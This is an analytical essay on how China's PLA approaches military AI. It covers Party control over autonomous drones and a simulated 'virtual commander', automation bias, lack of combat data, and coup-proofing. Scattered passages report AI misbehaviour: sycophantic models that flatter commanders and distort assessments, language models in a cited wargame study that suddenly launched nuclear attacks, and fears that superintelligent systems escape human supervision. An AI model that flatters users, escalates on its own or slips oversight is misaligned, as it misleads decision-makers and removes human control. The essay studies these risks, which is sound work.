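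The largest set of technical writings comes from RAND. In *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) reviewed public statements by senior officers and more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in 16 journals and newspapers linked to the PLA. Most of the work they describe concerns kill chains: detecting, recognising and tracking targets, guiding missiles, and dividing tasks among drones in a swarm. They conclude that PLA researchers expect swarms to fight other swarms, which would require complex coordination without continuous human oversight.

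The most striking passage in the review comes from two officers in an air defence brigade of the Eastern Theater Command, which faces Taiwan. They would issue target lists in real time, rather than assign weapons to targets in advance, and let a decision-support system match each target to a weapon, assign the strike tasks and finish by "autonomously closing the kill chain". They call the system decision support, but it would no longer offer options to anyone. The passage does not make clear whether a person would still draw up the target list, which is the most important choice. Even if a person does, the example shows that an army could call all its AI decision support and still delegate the choice of weapon, timing and route.

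Wang and colleagues also found little discussion of uncontrolled AI agency or the risk of escalation, whereas Takagi found plenty of both. This is probably partly because they read different kinds of writing. An engineer writing about path planning for drones has less reason to discuss the causes of war than a theorist writing a newspaper column. The 2026 article on AI agents puts loss of control first among the risks it lists, so the subject has not disappeared.

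Together, these writings support a narrower prediction than the one that concludes the reluctance argument. PLA writers mostly reserve final decisions about plans and operations for human commanders. They are much more comfortable with machines that act within a plan, and a few look forward to machines that do the planning as well.

How long the reservation lasts depends on the reason behind it. One objection, made in the article with the "humans plan" slogan, is that AI works within predefined boundaries and often lacks originality. This objection weakens as models improve. The argument that no machine can bear responsibility does not depend on how capable the machine is, and neither does the Party's wish to have its own people in charge. If PLA writers mean the performance objection most seriously, their reluctance is temporary.

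### What an official newspaper can show

PLA Daily is the newspaper of the CMC and prints nothing without authorization. Lim therefore treats its articles as evidence of which positions the institution is willing to approve, repeat and leave uncorrected for eight years, not of what officers privately believe. Lim likewise treats silence as a sign of what the institution allows itself to say, and the near-absence of arguments based on Party control needs the same caution.

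An article by two officers on the theory page is also not an order, so a brigade can ignore it without breaking a rule. Because the counts depend on phrases, an article that affirms the commander's final authority but lets drones pick their targets would probably count as firmly on the side of human command as one that forbids them to. The newspaper also has foreign readers. Beijing gives up nothing by affirming human control, and doing so is useful in arms control talks, although an editor who cared only about foreigners would have little need to repeat the point in Chinese 153 times in a year.

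An official newspaper is better evidence when its contributors complain, because it has little reason to invent faults in the army it speaks for. Two complaints from late 2026 point in opposite directions. In *在智能化赛道上奋勇争先*, a November column urging the PLA to compete harder in intelligentization, 张 (2026) says that some units with new equipment still plan by old experience and habits, and use intelligent platforms as if they were fighting a mechanized war. Two weeks later, Sun and Li warned commanders not to obey the algorithm.

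Both could be right, since one unit may ignore its software while another trusts it too much. Neither complaint fits the reluctance argument well. The units in the November column are reluctant, but the column blames habit and a poor understanding of data and algorithms. Wang and colleagues likewise list the weak AI literacy of military decision-makers among the problems that PLA publications acknowledge. Officers in democracies, who have no commissars, have been slow to adopt new weapons for the same reasons. An October essay on the trend towards intelligentization, 解放军报's *把握军事智能化发展时与势* (2026), opens with a similar point from Engels, that technical progress changes the way armies fight almost by force, and often against the will of their commanders.

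If the PLA turns out to be slow to delegate, Party control will be only one possible explanation. Researchers would want to check whether officers remain reluctant after learning to use the systems, and whether they are more reluctant where political stakes are higher, to distinguish the effect of Party control from habit. They cannot determine either from newspaper articles.

### A machine run from the centre

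The main objection to the reluctance argument is that it treats delegating to officers and delegating to machines as the same thing. A general who lets ten captains use their own judgement spreads discretion among ten people, each with his own fears and ambitions, but he keeps most of it if he writes one set of rules for three hundred drones. The drones can choose only within his rules, and if he changes them, every drone in contact has the new version a minute later. A Party that dislikes initiative in subordinates might therefore like such drones, because they move decisions from captains to headquarters.

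Mayer finds some support for this in the 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*. He writes that it recognises the need for flexibility in operations but presents AI as a way to speed up centralized decisions rather than to delegate autonomy. He suggests that AI may tighten Party control by letting senior leaders monitor operations in detail. Mayer's paper is short, and for its key sentence he cites an article by the scholar M. Taylor Fravel instead of the book itself, so it is weak evidence on its own. Wortzel reaches a similar view on different grounds. He expects everyone in the PLA, from senior leaders and commissars to private soldiers, to follow centrally directed orders more and more and to depend on automated decision-making to coordinate operations. He also expects this to leave the PLA more exposed to cyberattack.

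The finding about *Science of Military Strategy* contradicts the idea that Party control makes the PLA wary of AI in general. Taken literally, it does not contradict the prediction that machines will only advise, because software that gives a theatre commander a plan in five minutes instead of five hours speeds up the centre without deciding anything. The case of the three hundred drones is harder, because the centre writes the rules and machines apply them. Nobody approves the individual strikes, so this is delegation, but it takes no authority away from the people the Party trusts most.

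Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues describe a problem that creates pressure towards this kind of delegation. PLA researchers expect future war to overload human decision-makers with data. Some of them recommend mission command as the remedy, but Beijing's preference for political control stands in the way. The RAND team describes three possible futures, in which the PLA adopts mission command fully, adopts it unevenly, or stays centralized and decides more slowly and less well. Beijing might see machines that follow central rules as a way to avoid slower, worse decisions without fully adopting mission command. Beauchamp-Mustafaga told Military Times that advocates of mission command in the PLA would promise "decentralized execution while retaining high levels of Party control when it matters". Advocates of autonomous drones could make the same promise, and drones would not require the Party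 to trust junior officers.

There are good replies to the objection. The centre can only write rules for situations it foresees, and its attention is limited. Sun and Li warn that AI networks make it easy for a senior commander to start directing individual tactical actions, because they carry orders straight to the last unit and bring back continuous reports. They tell commanders to resist the "impulse" to skip echelons, because those who give in lose sight of the whole battle. Their warning suggests that some PLA officers already see AI as a tool for central control, and that others think this would make the army fight worse. The centre would also depend on reports from below, which, as Lim points out, frightened officers have reason to falsify.

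The argument is weakest where it depends on the link between headquarters and machine. Headquarters can control three hundred drones only while the radio link works, and a capable enemy will jam it in the first hour. The rules must specify in advance what happens then. The drones can turn back, which keeps the Party in control but abandons the attack, or they can carry on within limits that headquarters set that morning, when the ferry was still in port. 张 and 孟 want the network to keep working without its command post. Sun and Li want the commander to keep intervening at the key points, which he cannot do without a link. The reluctance argument implies that the PLA will program its drones to turn back.

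## Whether military AI threatens the Party's command of the army

If headquarters programs its drones to continue their attack when the enemy jams the radio link, they may sink a ship that Beijing no longer wants sunk, even though the CMC lawfully ordered the launch. Whether that would violate the principle that the Party commands the gun depends on whether the principle requires only that the Party authorize an attack or also that it be able to stop one.

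Mao's principle that the Party commands the gun was aimed at people, above all generals who might turn their troops against the Party. On a narrow reading, it forbids anyone else to take over the army. A drone has no political ambitions, so it would violate this rule only by helping a person who has them, such as an officer who could secretly change its instructions. On a broad reading, the army must use force when and how the Party wants. A machine could break that rule even if nobody rebelled, by doing something the Party did not choose and could not stop. *The Transformation of the Chinese People's Liberation Army into a 'World-class Military'*, from the German think tank SWP, describes securing Party rule as the PLA's primary task, which fits the narrow reading. The chairman's right to decide all major military matters fits the broad one better.

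### Three kinds of authority

Command over an armed force includes the legal right to order it to fight, which in China belongs to the CMC. It also includes the power to decide what the force should achieve, where it may go and what it may attack. Finally, it includes the practical ability to stop the force, which requires a working communications link, enough time and someone who notices that something is wrong.

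In a division of soldiers, the commander who receives the Party's order usually also interprets its limits and can halt the troops. With software, different people can hold these powers. Suppose the CMC authorises an attack on enemy warships in a strait, and the drones' software estimates the probability that each ship is a warship. Months earlier, an engineer set the drones to attack at 90 percent. At 70 percent they would sink more warships but also more ferries. Her choice affects how many civilians die, and the CMC's order does not mention it. A naval operator has some of the same power if his console lets him widen the search area.

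A machine can act too fast for an officer to stop it, even when the communications link works. If a drone takes eight seconds from spotting a ship to hitting it, and an officer needs thirty seconds to understand his screen, he can prevent only the later strikes.

Some PLA writers recommend moving authority in roughly this way. In *把握作战体系智能化演进特征*, a PLA Daily article on how combat systems become intelligentized, Sheng Fei, Liang Haimin and Song Zhifeng (2026) argue that passing orders down a hierarchy is too slow. They propose "rule empowerment", in which common rules of engagement and limits on authority are set in advance so that many "micro-decision centres" can act on their own. People would design the rules and be the final arbiters, but the article doesn't specify which people. This matters in the PLA because a drone could carry out a rule written by a laboratory in the same way as one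 written by a Party committee.

They also want the system to go on learning during a war. By the third week of fighting, the software would then differ from the version that passed its tests in peacetime, and nobody would have decided on all the changes. They recommend testing the system's stability before use, having humans review decisions at certain points, and switching to human judgement whenever the system's confidence is low. That switch would not catch errors the system makes with high confidence.

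### The AI commander in the laboratory

Chinese researchers have already put a machine in command of a whole campaign, though only in simulation. Chen reported the experiment in *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander* (South China Morning Post, 2024). Senior engineer Jia Chenxing led the team at the Joint Operations College of China's National Defense University in Shijiazhuang. The paper, *Virtual commander's operational decision-making model based on thinking simulation* by Jia, Ming and Ge, appeared in the February 2025 issue of a Chinese journal on command and simulation.

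The team built the "virtual commander" to stand in for senior officers in the computer simulations the PLA uses to test its plans for a war over Taiwan or in the South China Sea. A simulated campaign needs someone at the top to react to surprises. Senior commanders are few and busy, according to a longer version of Chen's story on the site Casawi, and simulations without them gave poor results. The virtual commander directs all the services in a joint campaign, identifies new threats, changes its plans when a battle goes badly and learns from victories and defeats. No human intervenes, so the researchers can simulate the same war repeatedly. Jia's team contrasted this with the US Army's AI, which serves only as a commander's "virtual staff".

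The researchers based the virtual commander on a theory of natural decision-making rather than trying to build a perfect strategist. According to the theory, experienced people under pressure seldom compare every option. They recognise a situation as similar to an earlier one and adopt a plan that seems good enough. The virtual commander likewise searches its memory for similar scenarios and settles for a satisfactory plan. Because people forget, the team also capped its memory, so it discards some knowledge when the memory is full.

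The virtual commander's default personality is that of a calm, seasoned strategist who does not act on emotion, but the researchers can make it bolder or more careful. To illustrate how commanders differ, Chen's story mentions Peng Dehuai, who took risks against American forces in Korea, and the cautious, meticulous Lin Biao. EurAsian Times' *China Unveils World's 1st Virtual Military Commander* states that the machine mimics such generals, which is probably a misreading. Both men are awkward models for a Party army, since Mao purged Peng in 1959 and Lin died in 1971 while fleeing China after an alleged plot against Mao. The published accounts do not mention a setting for the machine's loyalty.

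Chen says the virtual commander is confined to the laboratory because China forbids AI to lead the armed forces, the Party commands the gun, and only the CMC may mobilise the PLA. The paper's abstract, however, describes it as a component for simulations that run without people, so it may stay in the laboratory because it was built for simulation. The rule Chen describes would probably keep it there anyway. But nobody has reported that the team asked to use it in the field and was refused, so the "cage" is weaker evidence of Party caution than the headline suggests.

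In the simulation, the machine has the right to command every unit, while the researchers choose its personality and memory size and can end the run. In a real war, the Party would insist on keeping the right to command, but might lose the power to set up the machine and to stop it. Jia's team also describes the top commander as the operation's sole core decision-maker, and the accounts mention no simulated commissar or Party committee. A real PLA general has to consult others, so a plan that works in the simulation may work less well in practice.

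### Advice, lost contact and flattery

Even a machine that only gives advice, which seems the least threatening kind, could weaken the Party's control. A brigade commander who has accepted the last two hundred plans his software recommended still has the legal right to refuse the next one, but he will refuse only if he notices something wrong with it. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) argues that commanders develop intuition through practice and that automation bias, the habit of deferring to a machine, replaces their judgement. It also warns of "algorithmic monoculture", in which everyone relies on the same models and nobody sees what the models miss. The commissar and the committee ought to provide a second opinion, but they can't do that well if they rely on the same software for their briefings.

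The American military came close to a serious mistake of this sort in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. According to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN, an intelligence report wrongly identified a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had used a chatbot to combine public information with secret intercepts about the cargo, and then used AI to write the report. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in the Party-run Global Times that summarises CNN's account, relates that aircraft were already in the air and troops were preparing to board when people reviewed the report more closely, found the error and stopped the operation. The chatbot had no authority over anyone and had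 not recommended an attack.

Beijing recognises this danger, at least in other countries. In March 2026, when asked about the US military's use of AI, Chinese defence ministry spokesman Jiang Bin objected to letting AI influence decisions about war too much and to letting algorithms control life and death. It is hard to define how much influence is too much. The commander who always accepts the software's plans could start refusing them at any time, so the Party has not permanently lost control. Until he does, the people who decided whether the software should favour speed or low casualties have more influence over his brigade than he does.

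A different problem arises when a swarm loses contact after launch, because it may keep attacking after the Party has decided to stop. Suppose the CMC orders an attack at dawn and agrees to a ceasefire at noon. It orders every unit to stop, but the enemy has jammed the link to one swarm, which sinks a ship at 12:40. The CMC gave both orders lawfully, and the strike fell within the limits it had set, but the army has used force against the Party's present wishes. On the broad reading, this plainly violates Mao's principle.

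However, a ballistic missile cannot be recalled either, and armies do not think they have lost command of one when they fire it. Someone chose the missile's target before launch, though, while the swarm chooses its targets afterwards. How serious the loss of control is therefore depends on how much is still undecided when contact ends. A swarm limited to ten minutes and three attacks off an enemy naval base has little left to decide, but one operating for six hours in a busy strait has a lot.

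The Party has also had to deal with losing contact with submarines, and in 1989 it responded by sending a temporary Party committee to sea. It cannot put a committee aboard a drone, but it can set a short time limit after which the drones stop attacking. An enemy who knows about the limit could jam the link and wait for the time to run out.

A model that flatters a commander takes no authority from him and may even make him feel more in control. *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reports that a June 2026 PLA Daily article traces sycophancy to the way developers train models, including their use of human feedback. If people who rate a model's answers prefer the ones that agree with them, training will reinforce agreement. The article warns that such a model can enclose its user in an "information cocoon" and validate a choice he has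 already made by distorting assessments and ignoring alternatives. The predicted results are more tactical and strategic miscalculations, more losses and more collateral damage. Wang and colleagues found that PLA publications had already discussed information cocoons as a source of error in 2024 and 2025.

In *Digital Yes-Men*, legal scholar Kwik (2025) treats sycophancy, the tendency of AI to agree with its user, as an emerging risk for any army that uses AI to plan or choose targets. According to the Asser Institute, the Dutch research centre where he works, he recommends better design and better training. The PLA may need both more than most armies. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025) describes a system in which subordinates already filter intelligence to suit the leadership. The commander and the commissar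 on a Party committee might each consult the model before a meeting and arrive with opposite views, both more certain than before. If the chairman consulted it, nobody could overrule the result. The Party would still give the orders, as Mao's principle requires, but it would base them on its own opinions, repeated back to it by the model.

### Chinese writing on losing control

PLA writers have discussed these dangers since at least 2019, usually indirectly. Metcalf found only a handful of reasonably authoritative texts on military AI ethics, and notes that they often summarise Western scholars' worries instead of recommending a policy, because the Party sets policy. One PLA-funded study of lethal autonomous weapons, from the National University of Defense Technology, cited only foreign publications and concluded that, for now, the best weapon systems combine humans and machines.

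The texts cover all three kinds of authority without separating them. In 2019, specialists at the PLA's Academy of Military Science asked what rules should govern unmanned vehicles when "the power of choice is decided by the algorithm". They also raised the possibility that a superintelligence might enslave humanity. A 2020 PLA Daily article warned that responsibility for a smart weapon's mistake would spread among its designers, producers, managers, users and supervisors. These are roughly the people to whom the power to set limits can pass.

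In 2021 the same newspaper ran a column with a debate between two contributors, Liang and Hong. Liang expected unmanned systems to eventually do nearly all the fighting, with very few human casualties. Hong replied that humans must keep the "right to fire", and that more intelligent weapons would require more high-level commanders. Because the newspaper printed two nearly opposite views, Metcalf inferred that the PLA, and by extension the Party, had not settled on a position.

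He expected the PLA to use AI to improve its existing weapons in the near term, not to field fully autonomous ones. But he would be surprised if it solved the problem of control to its own satisfaction and still did not field them, whatever it said in public. His few texts date from 2019 to 2021, before officers had large language models that could produce arguments against their views.

In January 2025, PLA Daily published *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025), an article on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human intelligence. It came from the same college as the virtual commander. The article is unlikely to be idle speculation, since Hu Xiaofeng is a major general who designed the PLA's first large computer wargaming system.

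Rong and Hu see a dilemma in whether an army should give AGI the authority to fire. If it refuses, its intelligent weapons deter much less, and if it agrees, it puts human lives in the hands of machines that have no relation to humans. They mention a wargaming study in which language models suddenly launched nuclear attacks, and cite the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton's remark that he has never seen something less intelligent control something more intelligent. They doubt that people could supervise a machine that surpassed them, and they raise the historian Yuval Noah Harari's idea that computers don't need killer robots because they can get humans to pull the trigger. In that case, people would still hold the legal right to order force.

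They conclude that AI must remain under human control and stay "aligned" with human values, but do not explain how. Like the texts Metcalf read, their article does not mention the Party. The omission matters because a weapon can be under human control without being under the Party's, as when an engineer quietly lowers a drone's threshold for attack. The article's English translator found no visible follow-up to the larger fears it raised, as PLA writing turned to practical matters such as procurement. Sheng, Liang and Song still named loss of control among the risks of intelligentization in November 2026, however.

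### Whether software keeps limits better than officers

Officers, like machines, do not carry out the Party's wishes perfectly. An officer ordered not to fire north of a certain line may fire anyway because he is frightened, has misread the chart or thinks the order foolish. A drone with the line in its software will normally turn back, and its log will record whether it did. Major General Zhu, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, wants AI to automate decisions in real time, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026). Precise limits would make that easier for the Party to accept.

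Software follows limits best when a programmer can express them in numbers, such as an area, a period or a maximum number of attacks. It does less well with an order to spare neutral ships. A drone that mistakes a neutral patrol boat for an enemy one will sink it without detecting that it has broken the order. No sensor measures whether an attack would widen the war or embarrass Beijing. A commissar is supposed to judge such things, and a good one may see that the situation has changed since the Party wrote its instructions.

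Even when the committee sets precise limits, an engineer has to turn them into code. The engineer may write something other than what the committee meant, and the software may fail to follow what the engineer wrote. A committee that cannot check the code has to trust the engineer much as it used to trust the general.

The Party could require a committee to approve every change to a weapon's limits, and retest the software each time. That would keep the power to set limits with vetted people, but it would be somewhat slower. It would also rule out much of the wartime learning that Sheng, Liang and Song want, because a system that adapts between committee meetings has changed without the Party's approval.

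## What the lack of war experience since 1979 does to trust in AI

A committee that retests its weapons software after every change learns how the software behaves in the test. Only people who know war can judge whether the test resembles war, and the PLA fought its last war in 1979.

### The combat record

Chinese troops invaded Vietnam in February 1979 and withdrew after about four weeks. Infantry and artillery went on fighting over hills along the border for much of the 1980s, and in 1988 the two navies clashed at Johnson South Reef. Since then the PLA has fought only in small encounters. The best known was in June 2020, when Chinese and Indian soldiers fought with clubs and stones in the Galwan Valley. Twenty Indians died and, by Beijing's count, four Chinese.

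Chinese warships have also escorted merchant ships past pirates since 2008, and Chinese soldiers have served as peacekeepers. According to China Brief's *Learning Without Fighting*, such missions offer little experience relevant to a war against a strong enemy. The PLA's shows of force at sea and in the air come somewhat closer. Tirk describes how the PLA treats them as a chance to "use the enemy to train the troops". Crews see how a real opponent's ships and aircraft respond, but they do not come under fire.

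Senior Chinese officers have long admitted that the PLA lacks combat experience. Zhang Youxia said in 2009 that it was falling further behind foreign armies every day because they were fighting and it was not. His removal in 2026 helped leave the top of the PLA without anyone who had substantial operational experience. *The Chinese Military Speaks to Itself, Revealing Doubts* (Blasko 2019) quotes Zhang's 2009 remark and explains "peace disease", the Chinese newspapers' term for soldiers taking shortcuts and going through the motions in training because they do not expect to fight. The term dates from the late 1980s, and PLA Daily used it or two related terms about 565 times between 2012 and mid-2018.

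The PLA's inexperience of war can make AI attractive as a substitute for the judgement its officers lack. It also leaves the PLA with too little real data to train and test the AI, and with officers who may not notice when it is wrong. These last two problems are reasons for the PLA not to rely on AI, however much it wants to, though analysts tend to treat all three effects as pointing towards a more automated PLA.

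### The five incapables

The PLA's best-known criticism of its own officers is the "five incapables" (五个不会), a slogan from 2015. According to Blasko's testimony to a US congressional commission, *PLA Weaknesses and Xi's Concerns about PLA Capabilities* (2019), the slogan means that some commanders cannot judge a situation, understand what their superiors intend, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with the unexpected. PLA Daily had used it in 163 articles by the end of 2018, and the Taipei Times (2023) reported that it was still in use.

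The slogan does not specify how many commanders "some" is, but Blasko suspects that it means too many. The number of articles is a poor measure of incompetence because units that know their superiors want to hear about problems report the same ones again and again, a habit that Blasko says the PLA calls the "problem show". Blasko and Gunnell, in *Assessing the PLA's Strengths and Weaknesses for Achieving the PRC's Goals*, advise comparing the PLA's self-criticism with what it does. In 2016 it held 17 large exercises expressly to correct the five incapables, so its leaders evidently took these failings seriously.

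Each of the five has at least a rough counterpart in the software the PLA is trying to buy. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, who make the substitution argument, examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024 (*China's Military AI Wish List*, 2026). The table pairs the slogan with requests they describe, and its last column shows what a commander would still have to supply. The pairing is an interpretation.

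| Some commanders cannot | Software the PLA has requested | What the software leaves to the commander |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the situation | Programs that merge satellite, radar, sonar and video data, recognise targets and map major events | Knowing which reports to doubt |
| Understand what superiors intend | Systems that link several levels of command (a weak match) | Working out what the superior would want once his order no longer fits |
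| Make operational decisions | Planning aids for responding to major events | Deciding what is worth risking |
| Deploy troops | Control of more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles, and links between reconnaissance and supporting fire | Deciding what to hold back |
| Deal with the unexpected | Forecasts of unrest, political tension and natural disasters | Reacting to whatever the forecast missed |

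Software can help an officer most with judging the situation, because much of that work is sorting more reports than anyone could read, and least with understanding his superior. Suppose a brigade commander has orders to hold a bridge, and the enemy cuts the supply road that the bridge was meant to protect. A program can repeat or summarise the order, but the commander has to know why his general wanted the bridge to decide whether to keep holding it.

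The purchases do not prove that inexperience is the motive. Probasco and colleagues point out that the United States, Israel and Ukraine use similar systems, and their officers have plenty of recent war experience. The volume of battlefield data gives every army a reason to buy them. China's leaders also fear being overwhelmed in a fast-moving conflict, according to The Decoder's summary of the researchers' argument. Many of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was trying out prototypes.

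CW Pakistan's *China Deploys Battlefield AI Command System That Outperforms Human Commanders* (2026) reports that the PLA has deployed an AI agent to support decisions at battalion level, and that it beats human commanders by 43 percent in decision speed. However, slowness is not one of the five incapables, and deciding faster will not help an officer who misjudges situations.

### Too little war to learn from

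The fullest account of the data problem, Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), is now partly out of date. It draws on 130 Chinese journal articles published between 2020 and 2022 and concentrates on the 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of them, engineers and researchers in the defence industry 16, and academics at civilian universities 12.

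Several of these writers worried that China, having fought no war for more than four decades, lacked the combat data to train intelligent weapons. The PLA could use data from exercises instead, but exercises lack the scale and intensity of combat, so a system trained on them might behave differently in battle. Simulations took a lot of time and money. Experts at the Dalian Naval Academy also complained that the PLA kept some of its existing data on paper and seldom digitised it.

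The writers noted that no one can test an autonomous weapon in every situation and that China lacked agreed standards for deciding when one had passed. They also feared automation bias and accidental escalation.

Bresnick searched for terms such as "nuclear weapons" or "strategic stability" alongside AI, which probably turned up more anxious articles than a search about logistics would have. He also warns that many of the writers had no access to secret programmes. Some of their claims about the technology are out of date, such as that AI could not reason beyond mathematical calculation. General-purpose models now learn from enormous amounts of text, including military history, so an army can get useful planning advice from them without any battle data of its own.

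The complaint about combat data has held up better. Lim found that the number of PLA Daily articles linking AI to the quality or supply of its data rose from nine in 2018 to 77 in 2025, with another 71 in the first half of 2026. The newspaper warned that skewed data could lead a model to waste fire on secondary targets. It also warned that a model trained on a narrow set of examples could score well in evaluations but still perform badly, a problem it calls "high score, low ability".

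How much the PLA's lack of war experience matters depends on what the AI is used for. A program that tells frigates from freighters can learn from peacetime photographs, because a frigate looks much the same on the first day of a war. Jamming, smoke and decoys will make the program less accurate, but engineers can imitate those to some extent. A program that advises a theatre commander on how an American admiral will react to losing a carrier has no comparable data to learn from. The lack of war experience therefore matters least for simple systems that attack within set limits, and most for programs that advise senior headquarters, where the PLA's doubts about its officers make such advice most tempting.

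### Simulation as a substitute for experience

The PLA mainly tries to make up for its lack of war experience with simulated combat. In two early examples described in China Brief, an AI system called Prophet 1.0 beat human teams seven to one in a September 2017 wargame without any human help, and another, Xiao Yi, beat players from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Tsinghua University six to two in April 2018. Such matches can train officers and produce records that later programs can learn from. Even then, China Brief raised the question of whether the PLA might overestimate how far the lessons of a game apply to a real war.

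Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, describes the same double purpose for AI-enabled simulation, which would train forces that have never fought and supply data for an eventual "command brain". She considers AI-enabled command a distant prospect and counts a lack of trustworthy data among the main obstacles. The Foreign Policy Research Institute is more sceptical and calls AI a "combat substitute". It argues that simulations leave out the chaos of real fighting, so an opponent who does something unexpected could defeat an army that relies on algorithm-generated tactics. The worry is reasonable, but the institute offers no test results to support it, and a program that has played millions of games may have encountered more unexpected moves than a general who has fought one campaign.

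The bigger problem with simulated experience is what the programmers have to assume. Suppose a PLA simulator gives each anti-ship missile a 40 percent chance of hitting an American destroyer. If the missiles succeed or fail independently, the chance that all six missiles in a salvo miss is 0.6 to the sixth power, or about 5 percent, so the chance of at least one hit is about 95 percent. Software trained in this simulator will fire six missiles and save the rest.

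If each missile's true chance of hitting is 10 percent, because the destroyer's defences are better than anyone in China guessed, six missiles have a 47 percent chance of scoring at least one hit, and the attacker would need 29 to reach 95 percent. Running the simulation another million times would not reveal the mistake, and would increase the software's calculated confidence that six missiles are enough.

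Flight simulators work well because engineers have measured how real aircraft fly. Nobody has comparable measurements of a war between China and the United States. The PLA can reduce the risk of training its software on wrong assumptions by varying them, so that the software also learns to fight when few missiles get through, but someone still has to decide how likely that is.

### Officers who cannot tell when the machine is wrong

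An experienced commander might sense that the plan for six missiles uses too few. Air University doubts that a Chinese officer would, because an army that has not been in a conflict does not know what "right looks like". He may also have trained on the same simulator used to train the software, and so have learned the same mistake.

A PLA officer needs a sense of when to rely on his software and when to overrule it. People usually learn this by comparing predictions with results. A fisherman who hears the weather forecast every morning and then goes to sea soon knows how far to believe it. In peacetime, the officer can check his software only against exercises, and units have falsified some of those.

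An officer without war experience may trust a machine too little as well as too much. Blasko cites PLA reports that some commanders are afraid, unwilling or unable to use the new kinds of forces assigned to them. After losing an exercise in 2018, a battalion commander equipped with China's newest tanks explained that his unit had studied the older ones and did not yet fully understand the new. An officer like him might well ignore good advice from an AI. Inexperience thus makes an officer worse at judging when to rely on AI, and it is hard to predict whether he will trust it too much or too little.

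A poor commander may still be right to follow a machine whose errors he cannot detect. If he makes the right choice six times in ten and the software does so nine times in ten, he does best by always following the software, even if he does not understand it. This is the strongest case for using AI as a substitute for judgement.

The case for substitution does require the software to be right nine times in ten in war, and the PLA can only have got that figure from simulations and exercises. If the software were right only four times in ten against a real enemy, the commander would do better alone, but he might lose several battles before he realised it. The shortage of data therefore weakens the case for substitution more than the officers' inability to spot errors does, because an army that knew its software's true record could tell them when to obey it.

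### Learning from other people's wars

The PLA can learn from wars it does not fight. Probasco and colleagues found a request for AI that could rapidly translate Ukrainian texts, documents and images, which suggests that someone in the PLA wants to study the war in Ukraine closely. Engineers can also use published drone footage from Ukraine to train programs that recognise tanks. But somebody has to label the footage, and a blurred shape may be a tank or a decoy. The writers Bresnick studied pointed out that confusion and deception make battle data hard to label reliably.

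A Chinese admiral planning a blockade can learn from the war with Iran without losing a ship. Morreale (2026), in *Two navies, no war*, notes that even the US Navy has been unable to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, and that clearing its mines could take six months once the fighting stops. Yet foreign wars reveal little about how the PLA's own networks and officers would cope with jamming and heavy losses. Chinese officers can read about the American chatbot error over a Chinese ship's cargo, but that does not show them which mistakes their own analysts would miss.

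Combat experience can also mislead. Vermilion China's *From the Sands of Helmand to the Shores of Tainan* argues that very little in the Iraq and Afghanistan campaigns resembles a future war in the Pacific. Software trained on records of those campaigns could be as wrong about the Taiwan Strait as software trained in a simulator, and its users might trust it more because the data came from a real war. By the same reasoning, the PLA loses less than it seems to when its last veterans of the 1980s hill fighting on the Vietnamese border leave, since that fighting taught them nothing about drones at sea. The National Interest's *China's Lack of Military Experience Might Cost It in a Real Fight* (2019) discusses the RAND analyst Timothy Heath, who thought the inexperience might not matter very much.

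No other military has recent experience of the kind of war the PLA is preparing for either. Shugart (2026), in *The Risks of Downplaying China's Military*, notes that the US Navy last fought a near-equal at Leyte Gulf in 1944. Only two ships now in its service have sunk an enemy warship. One is a sailing ship from the War of 1812, and the other is the submarine that sank an Iranian frigate. Morreale adds that neither the Chinese nor the Japanese navy has fought a modern war at sea. The Americans would start with an advantage because their destroyers have recently come under live fire, but Shugart warns against inferring much from a war with a far weaker opponent. None of these navies has records of a modern fleet battle to test its software against.

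Morreale expects the side that adapts faster to win a first clash. For a Chinese captain, adapting might mean noticing after two failed salvos that his software overestimates how well his missiles work, and firing far more than it recommends. He would then have to justify the extra missiles to a Party committee whose own estimates came from the same simulator.

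## Coup-proofing and its cost in military effectiveness

An army may fight badly because it has had no practice, as the PLA might, or because its ruler fears a more capable one. An army that can defeat a foreign enemy can also overthrow its own ruler, and some rulers accept a weaker army to lower that risk.

Autocrats have reason to fear their militaries. *How the Party Commands the Gun* (Mattingly 2022) cites research finding that, of the autocratic regimes that collapsed between 1946 and 2010, coups brought down 35 percent, mass revolts 25 percent, and foreign powers fewer than 5 percent. Soldiers led or supported about nine in ten of the successful coups since 1949. Coup-proofing refers to the measures a ruler takes to make it harder for the military to overthrow him.

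### What a plotter needs

A colonel who wants to seize the capital with his tank brigade needs soldiers who will follow him against the government, live ammunition, an excuse to move his tanks, and neighbouring commanders who will join him or stay in their barracks.

The ruler can obstruct a colonel's coup at each step. If he promotes officers for loyalty, the colonel is less likely to be a plotter. If he rotates commanders often, the brigade hardly knows the colonel and has little reason to risk prison for him. Restricting live-fire exercises near the capital deprives the colonel of ammunition and an excuse to move troops. If officers may not talk freely to colleagues in other units, he cannot sound them out, and a political officer in the brigade's headquarters may notice odd orders. The ruler can also station a rival force in the capital, with better tanks and a relative in command.

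In a war, a coup-proofed brigade has a colonel chosen for his politics and crews who have seldom fired their guns. The colonel does not know the officer on his flank and is nervous about calling him. He may also need the ruler's permission to move because, as Talmadge (2016) explains in *Different Threats, Different Militaries*, rulers who fear coups tend to centralize command, even over tactical matters.

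### Rival armies in the Middle East

*Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan 1999) studies Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria. Syria had fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970, when Hafez al-Asad seized power. Asad and Iraq's Saddam Hussein had both lost wars but were still in power when Quinlivan wrote.

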